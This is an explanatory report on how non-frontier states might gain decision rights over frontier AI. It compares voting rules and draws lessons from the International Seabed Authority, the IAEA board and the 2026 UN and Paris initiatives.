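# Decision rights for non-frontier states in governing frontier AI development

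## What say non-frontier states have over frontier AI today

Frontier AI means the most capable current AI systems. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, with China some months behind. These two countries are the frontier states, and every other country is a non-frontier state, including those that make chips or chip-making machines the developers cannot do without, such as South Korea and the Netherlands. Because the effects of frontier AI cross borders, diplomats and researchers have proposed giving non-frontier states a formal share in governing it, through votes, vetoes or board seats. Some proposals would give every state an equal vote, and others would tie votes to money or use. Some writers would instead leave the decisions with the leading states.

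### Who decides on a release

The company that develops a new model normally decides whether to release it and to whom, under the law of its home state. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how the US government intervened in June 2026. The US developer Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI, another US developer, from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions.

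Anthropic said it did not believe the restrictions were warranted, according to the trade publication Capacity. President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed US officials' recognition that frontier models were potentially dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". He could do little more than comment. Two companies and one government made every decision in the episode. The partner governments that lost access had no vote on the cut-off or its reversal, and neither did countries outside the partner group, whose banks and hospitals may have to withstand attacks by hackers using such models.

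### What counts as a decision right

A decision right is a formal power to take a decision, to block it, or to help take it. A rough test is whether the rules themselves would produce a different outcome if the holder said no. Most of what international bodies offer on AI fails this test, though it can still be worth having:

- Consultation obliges the decision-maker to listen. It can then do as it likes.
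- Information lets a state learn what others have done or found. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, gave an example at a panel in February 2026 that Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records: 25 organisations in nine countries had filed reports under the code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that the G7 began.
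- Benefit-sharing gives a state access, money or training. Access to Mythos was a benefit of this kind, and the fifteen partners found out how quickly a frontier state can take one back.

States have power over their own markets. The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for models that companies place on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, wants something similar for small states. At a summit in November 2026, an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier lab's models in an emergency. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she said yes and that the switch should be a condition of the sale. Such a switch would protect Barbados from a product it had bought, but not from an AI agent that someone runs from another country against a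 Barbadian bank, which was the other half of the interviewer's question. Mottley said the lab should pay in that case. Market power covers domestic use, whereas the proposals considered here concern the development and release of models.

Several different decisions come up there, and a state could have a say in one and none in the rest.

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run. A large run needs enormous computing power, so governments could in principle see it coming, but at that stage nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Setting safety thresholds means fixing rules in advance, for instance that no company may release a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen unless the model has certain safeguards. States can take their time setting these rules, and one vote covers many later cases.

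A company can withdraw a model it offers through its own servers, as happened in June. It cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running it. A vote on publishing weights is therefore useless unless it happens before publication. The power to order inspections matters because states without it have to take the developer's word on everything else. The power to halt work, whether a training run or a model already in use, is the most drastic and the hardest to share, because an AI agent that has got into someone else's network may need stopping within the hour and governments seldom convene that fast.

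### Rules for voting

Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* calls the variety of these rules "bewildering". Courts and the UN General Assembly use majority rule, while bodies such as the World Bank and the Security Council require larger majorities and sometimes add weighted votes, separate chambers or vetoes. To compare these rules, suppose five states, A to E, belong to an AI body, and A and B are frontier states. C, D and E move to halt a training run in A, and A and B vote against.

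| Rule | How it works | What happens to the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | Each state has one vote, and more than half must agree | Passes, 3 to 2 |
| Supermajority | A larger share must agree, here two thirds, which means four of the five | Fails |
| Unanimity | Every member must agree | Fails, and would fail at 4 to 1 |
| Veto | A named member can block alone, here A | Fails, even if B changes sides |
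| Weighted votes, simple majority | Votes follow a measure such as computing power, here A 40, B 25, C 15, D 10, E 10 | Fails, 35 to 65 |
| Chamber voting | Members sit in groups and a motion must pass in each, here A and B in one, the rest in the other | Fails: 3 to 0 in one chamber, 0 to 2 in the other |
| Reserved seats | A small board decides, and the rules set seats aside for certain groups, here two of three for C, D and E | Passes, 2 to 1 |

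Real bodies combine these rules, and the combinations can be deceptive. If the weighted votes in the table were subject to a two-thirds threshold, A could block any motion alone, even if the charter never mentioned a veto, because the other four members have only 60 of the 100 votes. A member's share of the votes can also differ greatly from its voting power, which is how often its vote changes the result. If three states hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a motion needs 51, any two of them can pass it, so the state with 2 votes has as much power as either of the others.

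What happens when a motion fails matters at least as much as the voting rule. In the toy case, work continues unless the body votes to stop it, so unanimity protects A completely. If A instead needed the body's approval to release a model, the same unanimity rule would let C, D or E each block the release alone. We therefore learn little from hearing that a state would have a veto over frontier AI unless we also know whether the developer needs approval to proceed or can proceed until the body votes to stop it.

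### The nuclear bargain

Many AI proposals start from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other parties promise never to acquire any, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own board and voting rules. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In the AI version, non-frontier states would give up rival frontier projects and accept inspection, and the leaders would share the benefits and commit to safety rules. The comparison is disputed; McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, put the choice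 as "transferable lessons or false equivalence". The treaty is also an awkward model for decision rights, because it gives the non-nuclear states no vote on anyone's arsenal and cannot be amended without the consent of all five nuclear powers. An AI agreement based on it would need an added provision to give non-frontier states a vote.

### What existed in late 2026

Non-frontier states were active in AI diplomacy in the second half of 2026. They had two new UN bodies, a set of promises made in Paris, and two high-level calls for stronger measures, but none of these gave any state a binding vote over another state's AI.

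The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and assess existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI, while the dialogue brings governments and others together once a year to discuss cooperation and compare practice (Arab News, *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*). The panel presents an annual report to the dialogue. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told UN News (2025) that the dialogue would give all 193 member states "a seat at the table" for the first time.

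The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The dialogue gives all 193 states what the news site IT-Online called "an equal seat", but only for consultation, since the forum takes no decisions about anyone's models. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from July 2025, also confined both the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI.

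The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, went further in that companies signed it alongside governments. The text reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It lists neither the United States nor China. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results, and warn one another of serious incidents.

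The clauses on authority are more cautious. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their own control, including during training, which leaves the company in charge of any shutdown. They are to comply with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and those same authorities oversee compliance. For OpenAI or Anthropic at home, that would mean an American regulator, and the US government had not signed. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the call lacks teeth, which seems right as far as decision rights go. To strengthen it, Macron suggested making acceptance of its principles a condition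 of market access, but that is again a power over one's own market.

The presidents and prime ministers who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) wanted an institution. They published the declaration on 21 September, just before the leaders' week at the UN General Assembly. Finland and Norway initiated it, and leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it at launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries by the next day. The broad group included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (The Hague Insider, 2026) notes that the United States and China were missing.

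The signatories called for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with adequate access. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. These proposals cover thresholds and perhaps inspections, but leave out other decisions that states might share, namely those on training runs, releases and halts. They also don't specify who would vote or whether the standards would be binding. Convening states after a model crosses a threshold would also give them much less power than letting them decide what happens next.

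That week President Erdoğan of Türkiye, whose foreign minister had signed the declaration, went further and urged a UN convention on AI. Pakistan backed calls to pace frontier development but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The worry is reasonable, because a safety regime that only the frontier leaders control could shut everyone else out as effectively as the June restrictions did. In the same month President Trump brought together leading AI executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

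On 23 November, at the Barbados summit where Mottley spoke, Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted the framework within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His proposals included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that he also said countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. That is closer to a demand for decision rights than the September declaration, but having a voice does not necessarily mean having a vote, and he did not propose a voting rule. A secretary-general can only ask member states to act, and his term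 was due to end in December.

The Security Council is the one UN organ that can bind every member state. It has fifteen members, ten of them elected for two-year terms, and a substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The Council held a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), their proposals concerned incident reporting, common standards, verification and narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Formally, a non-frontier state on the Council already has a vote that could help to halt a training run in California or Hangzhou, but the United States or China, as permanent members, could veto the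 order. France, Britain and Russia can also veto Council action, but they cannot use the veto to stop a developer, because no developer needs the Council's permission to train or release a model.

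## An equal vote for every state, and the seabed authority as its test

The simplest way to give non-frontier states a say is one vote each, as in the UN General Assembly. The legal argument for this is that the UN Charter treats states as sovereign equals, so having companies that reached a technology first doesn't give a state a better claim to decide for the rest. Governments of poorer countries have long made this argument. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey from a research group that works on advanced AI, describes developing countries' opposition to weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1964 they set up UNCTAD, a UN trade forum with equal votes, as an alternative to the GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. Pakistan's warning in September 2026 against gatekeeping in AI belongs to the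 same tradition, though a state can ask not to be shut out without asking for any particular voting rule.

Exposure to harm is a different reason to give non-frontier states a say. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), published by the Toda Peace Institute, criticises a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that democracies coordinate AI regulation among themselves. A pathogen designed with a frontier model would not stop at the coalition's borders, and countries with few hospital beds and weak cyber defences would be among the worst hit. Ryan wants the most exposed states to have a central role in setting testing and reporting standards, and a body broader than any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The power to certify and restrict would be a decision right. This is a good argument for a say but a weaker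 one for an equal say, since exposure varies and an equal vote gives Nauru's twelve thousand people the same weight as India's 1.4 billion.

Ryan's other argument is about compliance. Inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in rival countries, and he thinks a system that advanced economies design and then present to everyone else is unlikely to win cooperation. Leading states should care about this even if they don't care about fairness, because a rule against publishing dangerous model weights fails if one country hosts them. But the argument supports requiring consent more than it supports equal votes, since a state can be outvoted on a rule it never agreed to. In the research that Forethought summarises, unanimity is associated with high compliance and weighted voting with lower compliance, while the advantage of majority voting is speed.

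*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025), an article in the magazine Tech Policy Press, sketches an institution of this kind called the Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO). Bayer, a law professor in Budapest, thinks that states as far apart as the United States and China can agree only on something very basic, so the treaty would deal only with preventing an AI catastrophe and leave out human rights and jobs. It would set up oversight of work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any economically useful mental work), basic safety requirements and a crisis response. AI companies, researchers and civil society would take part, but governments could veto the basic ethical standards. Bayer expects the companies' presence to give the leading AI powers extra weight, even though states would have equal representation.

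GAITO would get its leverage from application programming interfaces (APIs), which connect AI models to other software. Anyone offering an API for highly capable AI would first sign a contract accepting GAITO's standards, and could lose access for breaking them. Bayer doesn't specify whether each government would hold the veto or they would share it. If each holds it, any one government could block a standard, which would restrain GAITO more than the developers. Enforcement could also stay with member states, as it does under the Paris Call.

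### How the International Seabed Authority votes

The International Seabed Authority already gives states that cannot mine the deep seabed a say over those that can. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national waters, and its minerals, the common heritage of humankind. A company that wants to mine there needs a sponsoring state and a contract from the Authority. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the Authority has more than 170 members, and nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

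Each member has one vote in the Assembly, which needs a two-thirds majority for decisions of substance. On anything that also falls to the smaller Council, however, the Assembly has to work from the Council's recommendation, and if it disagrees it can only send the matter back. The Council is therefore where a vote counts most. Its 36 members have one vote each, and the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which rewrote the Convention's mining provisions, sorts them as follows:

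| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals, with a place for the state that had the largest economy in 1994 | Consumers |
| B | 4 | States from among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | Investors |
| C | 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals from land, at least two of them developing states | Exporters |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as islands or landlocked countries | Developing states |
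| E | 18 | States chosen for regional balance | Developing states; the others in this group have no chamber |

Members try for consensus first. If that fails, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes cast, and it falls if a majority in any chamber opposes it. The chamber of investors has four members, so three of them can block a motion that the other 33 members support. A 2–2 split among the investors is not a majority, so it would not block the motion.

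A few matters always require consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. Under the United Nations' *Part XI The Area*, the mining chapter of the Convention, these include the rules for sharing the proceeds and the rules for mining itself, so a single Council member can delay either set. The Authority has been writing its mining code since 2014, and Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the July session again ended without one. The voting rule doesn't fully explain the delay, since 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause and much of the science is uncertain.

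Applications from companies follow nearly the opposite rule. A commission of 41 experts elected by the Council reviews each plan of work and votes by simple majority. If the commission recommends the plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of its voting members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If the Council takes no decision, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

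In a vote of all 36 Council members, a mining plan can go ahead even if 27 want to refuse it. For example, the consumers and the exporters might each favour refusal by 3 to 1 and the remaining 24 members by 20 to 4, while the investors favour the plan by 3 to 1. Refusal then has more than the 24 votes it needs overall but lacks the majority it also needs among the investors. If the experts recommended the plan, it goes ahead. If they recommended against it, the plan needs 24 votes in favour and fails with nine. The experts' recommendation therefore decides the outcome, since the members' opinions are the same in both cases.

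### Why the United States stayed out

Forethought's survey tentatively suggests ("It sounds as though") that the Authority would not accept weighted voting in 1994 and lost US participation as a result. The record contradicts most of this claim.

Voting was a real grievance at first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Law of the Sea Convention and U.S. Policy* (2006) lists decision-making in the Council and Assembly among the parts of the 1982 text that the United States found unacceptable, and President Reagan refused to sign. Most other rich countries had not ratified it either by July 1994, when the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) counted 61 ratifications, all but one from developing countries.

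The 1994 Agreement was meant to win over the industrial states. It introduced the chamber rule described above, ended compulsory technology transfer and production limits, and released members from having to finance the Authority's mining arm. The Council seat reserved for the largest economy of 1994 was in effect a permanent seat for the United States. The Nixon administration had proposed chamber voting in 1970, according to UNCLOS Debate, a website about US ratification. The United States signed the Agreement the day after the General Assembly adopted it.

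The treaty then went to the Senate, where ratification takes a two-thirds vote. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007) found that the new text met the objections of the United States and other industrial countries. The committee backed the treaty 19–0 in 2004 and 17–4 in 2007, with President George W. Bush in favour. The full Senate did not act after the first vote. After the second, The Washington Times (2007) reported that Republican leaders were collecting the 34 signatures needed to show they could block it. The United States has still not joined.

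Some opponents did object to the voting rules, because the rules gave the United States no veto. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* objects that the guaranteed U.S. seat would be on a Council where developing countries would always have a majority. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *US has permanent seat on ISA but not a veto*, added that the United States might assemble a blocking majority in its own chamber but could not stop other chambers from blocking mining rules it wanted. The committee's majority answered that any decision placing a substantive obligation on the United States would need U.S. consent.

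Each side was right about different decisions. Mining rules, the sharing of proceeds and amendments to the mining chapter all require consensus, so the United States could block them alone. It would need two allies among the consumers to block a decision made by ordinary vote. It could do very little to stop a rival's mining plan once the experts had endorsed it.

Other objections had nothing to do with voting. Two senators who opposed the treaty in 2007, Jim DeMint and David Vitter, quoted Reagan's diary for June 1982, in which he had decided not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". The executive branch accepted chamber voting in 1994, and since then the Senate's supermajority requirement has probably done more to keep the United States out than anything in the Authority's rules. A treaty giving other states votes over American AI would need the same supermajority.

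### Mining permits from outside

A 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the seabed in international waters. The law's standing under international law is disputed. In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries held exploration contracts from the Authority, announced that its US arm would apply under this law. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, responded that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

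The applications went ahead, and in June 2026 NOAA found a second company's exploration application in "substantial compliance" (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). By the end of September it had certified The Metals Company's exploration application. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announces a suit against the certification and describes it as the first since President Trump took office. In November, The Metals Company expected a decision by mid-December on both its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

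In November, the United States also awarded its first seabed leases, which cover US waters off American Samoa, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. One company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, according to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026).

The Authority opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries were still honouring their contracts. The subsidiaries challenged it before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ruled on 18 July 2026 that the inquiry could continue if it respected due process. Two days later the Council, following its experts' recommendation, extended one of those contracts by five years. Mongabay notes that a sister company was then seeking American permits for the same areas. Nauru, which sponsors the contract, was pleased with the extension;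 its ambassador had told the Council that seabed governance should be fair and workable for all countries, small islands in particular (PINA (2026)). The 46 governments that want a pause see fairness very differently, so although an equal vote gives small states weight, they don't have a common position.

The members' votes have not stopped the United States from processing applications for an area they regard as common property. Staying outside the Authority still has some drawbacks. The company kept its contract with the Authority, presumably as a fallback, and Greenpeace (2026) points out that the company's American venture relies on ships and equipment from Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch contractor whose home countries are members. The firmest check so far has come from a US federal court. Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026)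 reported on 30 November that the court had halted the administration's Pacific mining plans because regulators had failed to assess the risks to endangered marine life.

Giving every state an equal vote would be harder for AI than for the seabed. The Authority governs an area that no state owns, and mining it requires ships that anyone can watch. A developer in California trains its models in US territory, and no treaty designates those models as the common heritage of humankind.

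### Whether chambers can keep the leaders in

Critics of equal voting say that it drives away the states whose participation matters most, or leads them to keep the votes non-binding. The General Assembly is an example of the second outcome. Forethought notes that powerful states expected to lose votes there and made its resolutions non-binding. Defenders can reply that chambers protect a minority of leading states while every state keeps one vote.

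The seabed record gives the reply considerable support. By October 2007 the Convention had 155 parties, including every NATO member except Turkey and the United States, and most of those NATO members had waited for the 1994 Agreement before joining. But the Agreement also changed the terms on money and technology, so their decision to join can't be credited to chamber voting alone.

In *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work*, Bräuninger used data on the preferences of 150 states to model what the Council would have decided between 1996 and 2002 under four voting procedures. In the model, the procedures with chambers were more likely to produce stable outcomes that the states essential to the regime supported. When a single chamber decides many issues, a new majority can usually form around a different package and overturn the agreement. With several chambers, any change needs a majority in each,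 which narrows the bargaining to the differences between the groups. Mathematically, *k* chambers reduce a dispute over any number of issues to at most *k* − 1 dimensions, so four chambers leave at most three. The method works best when each chamber contains a group that is essential to the regime and has its own interests. These predictions cover only bargaining inside the Council, so they don't show whether a leader would join.

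In AI, the protection would depend on how the voting rule is worded, because there are only two frontier states. If the United States and China had a chamber of their own under the Seabed Council's rule, a motion would fail there only if both opposed it, since one of two is not a majority. The chamber would then give the United States no protection against a Chinese-backed motion to halt an American training run. If the rule instead required a majority of the chamber to vote in favour, either state could block a motion alone.

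Washington would surely insist on the second version, and the other 190 or so states could then pass only what both leaders accepted. Those states would still gain something, because the leaders could not use the body to adopt a rule of their own, such as a ban on new entrants to frontier development, without two thirds of the votes.

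## Board seats by technical rank and region, as at the IAEA

Another way to keep the leading states in is to give them guaranteed seats, but no veto, on a small board and let other states fill most of the remaining seats. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the NPT, does this. Its board has 35 members with one vote each. The outgoing board picks 13 for their technical standing, and the full membership elects the other 22 by region.

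The case for this arrangement is that a technical agency needs the states that know the technology, but a board chosen only for expertise would have little claim to speak for other states. India has argued both sides. At the drafting talks in 1956, its delegate warned that domination by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. By 1969, after twelve years in one of the technical seats, India welcomed the idea that geographical balance had to be combined with the constant participation of the most advanced states. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) tells this history from the agency's archives. The Philippines objected in 1988 that nothing could justify different classes of membership in a body open to all states.

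### How Article VI fills the seats

Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing board each year designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing raw nuclear material, chiefly uranium. If any of eight areas of the world has no member among the ten, the board also designates the most advanced member from that area. There are 13 designated members because the ten leave three areas uncovered, and there would be 15 if they left five uncovered.

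The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other 22. Twenty of these seats belong to particular areas, and the other two can each go to different areas within a group drawn from Africa, Asia and the Pacific. The table lists the area quotas alongside the designated members of 1973, when the rule specified nine instead of ten.

| Area | Elected seats | Designated members in 1973 |
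|---|---|---|
| North America | 0 | Canada, United States |
| Latin America | 5 | Brazil |
| Western Europe | 4 | Britain, France, Italy, West Germany |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Soviet Union |
| Africa | 4 | South Africa |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 | India |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | Australia |
| Far East | 1 | Japan |
| Floating | 2 | |

Designated members serve one year, and the board can reappoint them indefinitely. Elected members serve two years and can't stand for the following term. As early as 1969 the United States remarked that the board had "11 de facto permanent members".

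The Statute doesn't define "most advanced", so the sitting members judge one another. They have occasionally chosen on political grounds, as in 1977, when the board designated Egypt in place of apartheid South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear programme. But a state that meets the technical criterion usually keeps its seat. When the board made its designations in June 2026, the European Union (2026) called it unacceptable that Russia, a designated member, was violating another member's territory, while acknowledging that Article VI was the basis for the decision.

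Election by the whole membership did not protect poorer regions until the Statute reserved seats for them. Africa and the Middle East were at first a single area with one guaranteed elected seat, and the area's candidate for a floating seat lost in 1957. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment to guarantee the area three elected seats, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African state. The board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership".

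### Which decisions need two thirds

Most board decisions take a simple majority of the members present and voting, so abstentions don't count. The Statute requires a two-thirds majority to set the size of the budget, and the board can decide by simple majority that other categories of decision need two thirds. Forethought lists electing the director general and reconsidering rejected amendments as also needing two thirds. The General Conference needs two thirds to approve the budget, amend the Statute or suspend a member.

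When all 35 members vote, any twelve can defeat a motion that needs a two-thirds majority. In 1985 Belgium supported a plan for a larger board partly because it kept this "blocking third". Belgium thought no revision could succeed without it.

### The 1999 amendment

The IAEA board readily admitted a new technical power but has found it very hard to give other states more seats. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian members began asking for more elected places in 1977. That request was still unresolved in 1984, when China joined the agency and the board recommended adding a designated seat for China "unanimously and even without any discussion". China took the seat that year, although the amendment creating it did not enter into force until 1990.

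The other states waited until October 1999, when the General Conference approved an amendment for a board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. The amendment has not taken effect because two thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and by 2025 only 68 of the necessary 120 had done so. About one state a year has accepted it since 2017. The number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025 as the agency's membership grew, an average increase of more than one a year.

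The amendment's second condition may be even harder to meet. The board and the General Conference must each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that assigns every member state to an area. No such list exists. Arab states objected in the 1990s to having Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group, and no group has to take in a state it doesn't want. Twelve states still belong to no area, so they cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, belonged to no area for three decades until the Far East group let it in after the 2025 conference.

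As a result, the board has become less representative. It had seats for 23 of 60 members in the agency's first year and now has seats for 35 of about 180. An AI agency with similar amendment rules could be stuck for decades with the number of seats its founders chose, even if it could reassign its technical seats every year.

### The Iran vote of September 2026

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the inspection duties under the NPT, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Reporting the breach to the UN Security Council required a separate resolution (Reuters, in Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed one, and the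 board passed it on 9 September 2026.

Diplomats gave the Associated Press the result of the closed vote, which appears in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026): 23 in favour, three against and eight abstentions, with one member not voting because it was in arrears. China, Russia and Niger voted against. Since the other three nuclear powers sponsored the resolution, the votes divide as follows:

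| Board members | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five nuclear powers the NPT recognises | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The other 30 | 20 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

The nuclear powers were split, and the other 30 members decided the matter, since their votes alone would have carried the resolution 20 to 1. Not all of those 30 lack nuclear weapons, because they include India, which has them but never joined the NPT. Xinhua's *伊朗批评国际原子能机构理事会通过的伊核决议* (2026), a report in Chinese, names Brazil, South Africa, India, Egypt and Thailand among the abstainers. Niger held an elected seat, which it had won in September 2025. In 1977 its delegate had told the agency it would be absurd if the regions that mined the uranium could not make themselves heard on the board.

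Elected members therefore had a full decision right on this question, and they used it against the wishes of two nuclear powers. They did not control how the Security Council responded. When the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged a repeat of that response unlikely because Russia and China, which can veto Council action, opposed the referral.

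Eight days after the board's vote, Russia and China vetoed a related American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran. The draft had eleven votes in favour, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The Council met in October to discuss the referral, but Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

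The board also could not get its inspectors back into the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador told the board that safe access was "materially impossible" after the strikes, and his government wanted any return to be part of a wider diplomatic deal. Before the war, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The agency has been unable to verify the stock since.

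### No vote on the arsenals

The board has no authority over the weapons of the five recognised nuclear powers. It can't cap Russia's stockpile, order inspectors into an American warhead plant or stop China building more missiles.

This follows from the agency's limited mandate. Article III of the Statute allows it to apply safeguards to material or equipment it has supplied or supervises, to an arrangement whose parties ask for them, and to a state's own activities at that state's request. The NPT requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which must cover all their peaceful nuclear material. Under voluntary agreements, the five nuclear-weapon states each offer some civilian facilities for inspection and can exclude their military sites. India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the treaty, accept inspection only of particular facilities or materials.

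The agency's safety standards are similarly limited. They apply to its own operations and to projects it assists, and to other activities only where governments ask for them.

Non-nuclear states on the IAEA board therefore vote mainly on one another's compliance. Twenty of them (or nearly that many, depending on how Pakistan voted) could help send Iran to the Security Council, but no majority on the board could do the same to the United States over its arsenal. An AI agency with the same mandate might let Brazil and Kenya vote on whether a data centre in Malaysia had broken the rules, but not on a training run in California. Non-frontier states would need compulsory inspection of the leaders' most advanced work, which the IAEA's founders never gave its board and which changing the board's membership would not provide.

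### AI agencies on the IAEA model

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their systems and how they secured them. They wanted the authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

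These powers would apply to the frontier companies, including OpenAI, so the proposal goes well beyond what the IAEA can do to a nuclear power. However, the post leaves open who would govern the authority and how they would vote, so it is unclear whether non-frontier states would have any say.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, had proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency two years earlier, in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021). He modelled it on the IAEA and proposed that it coordinate states and enforce global red lines. He thought governments had to be actively involved in the public control of AI, because a harmful system might not be traceable to any one jurisdiction. Enforcing red lines is a stronger function than sharing advice, but its value to non-frontier states would depend on whether the agency could act against a frontier state that objected.

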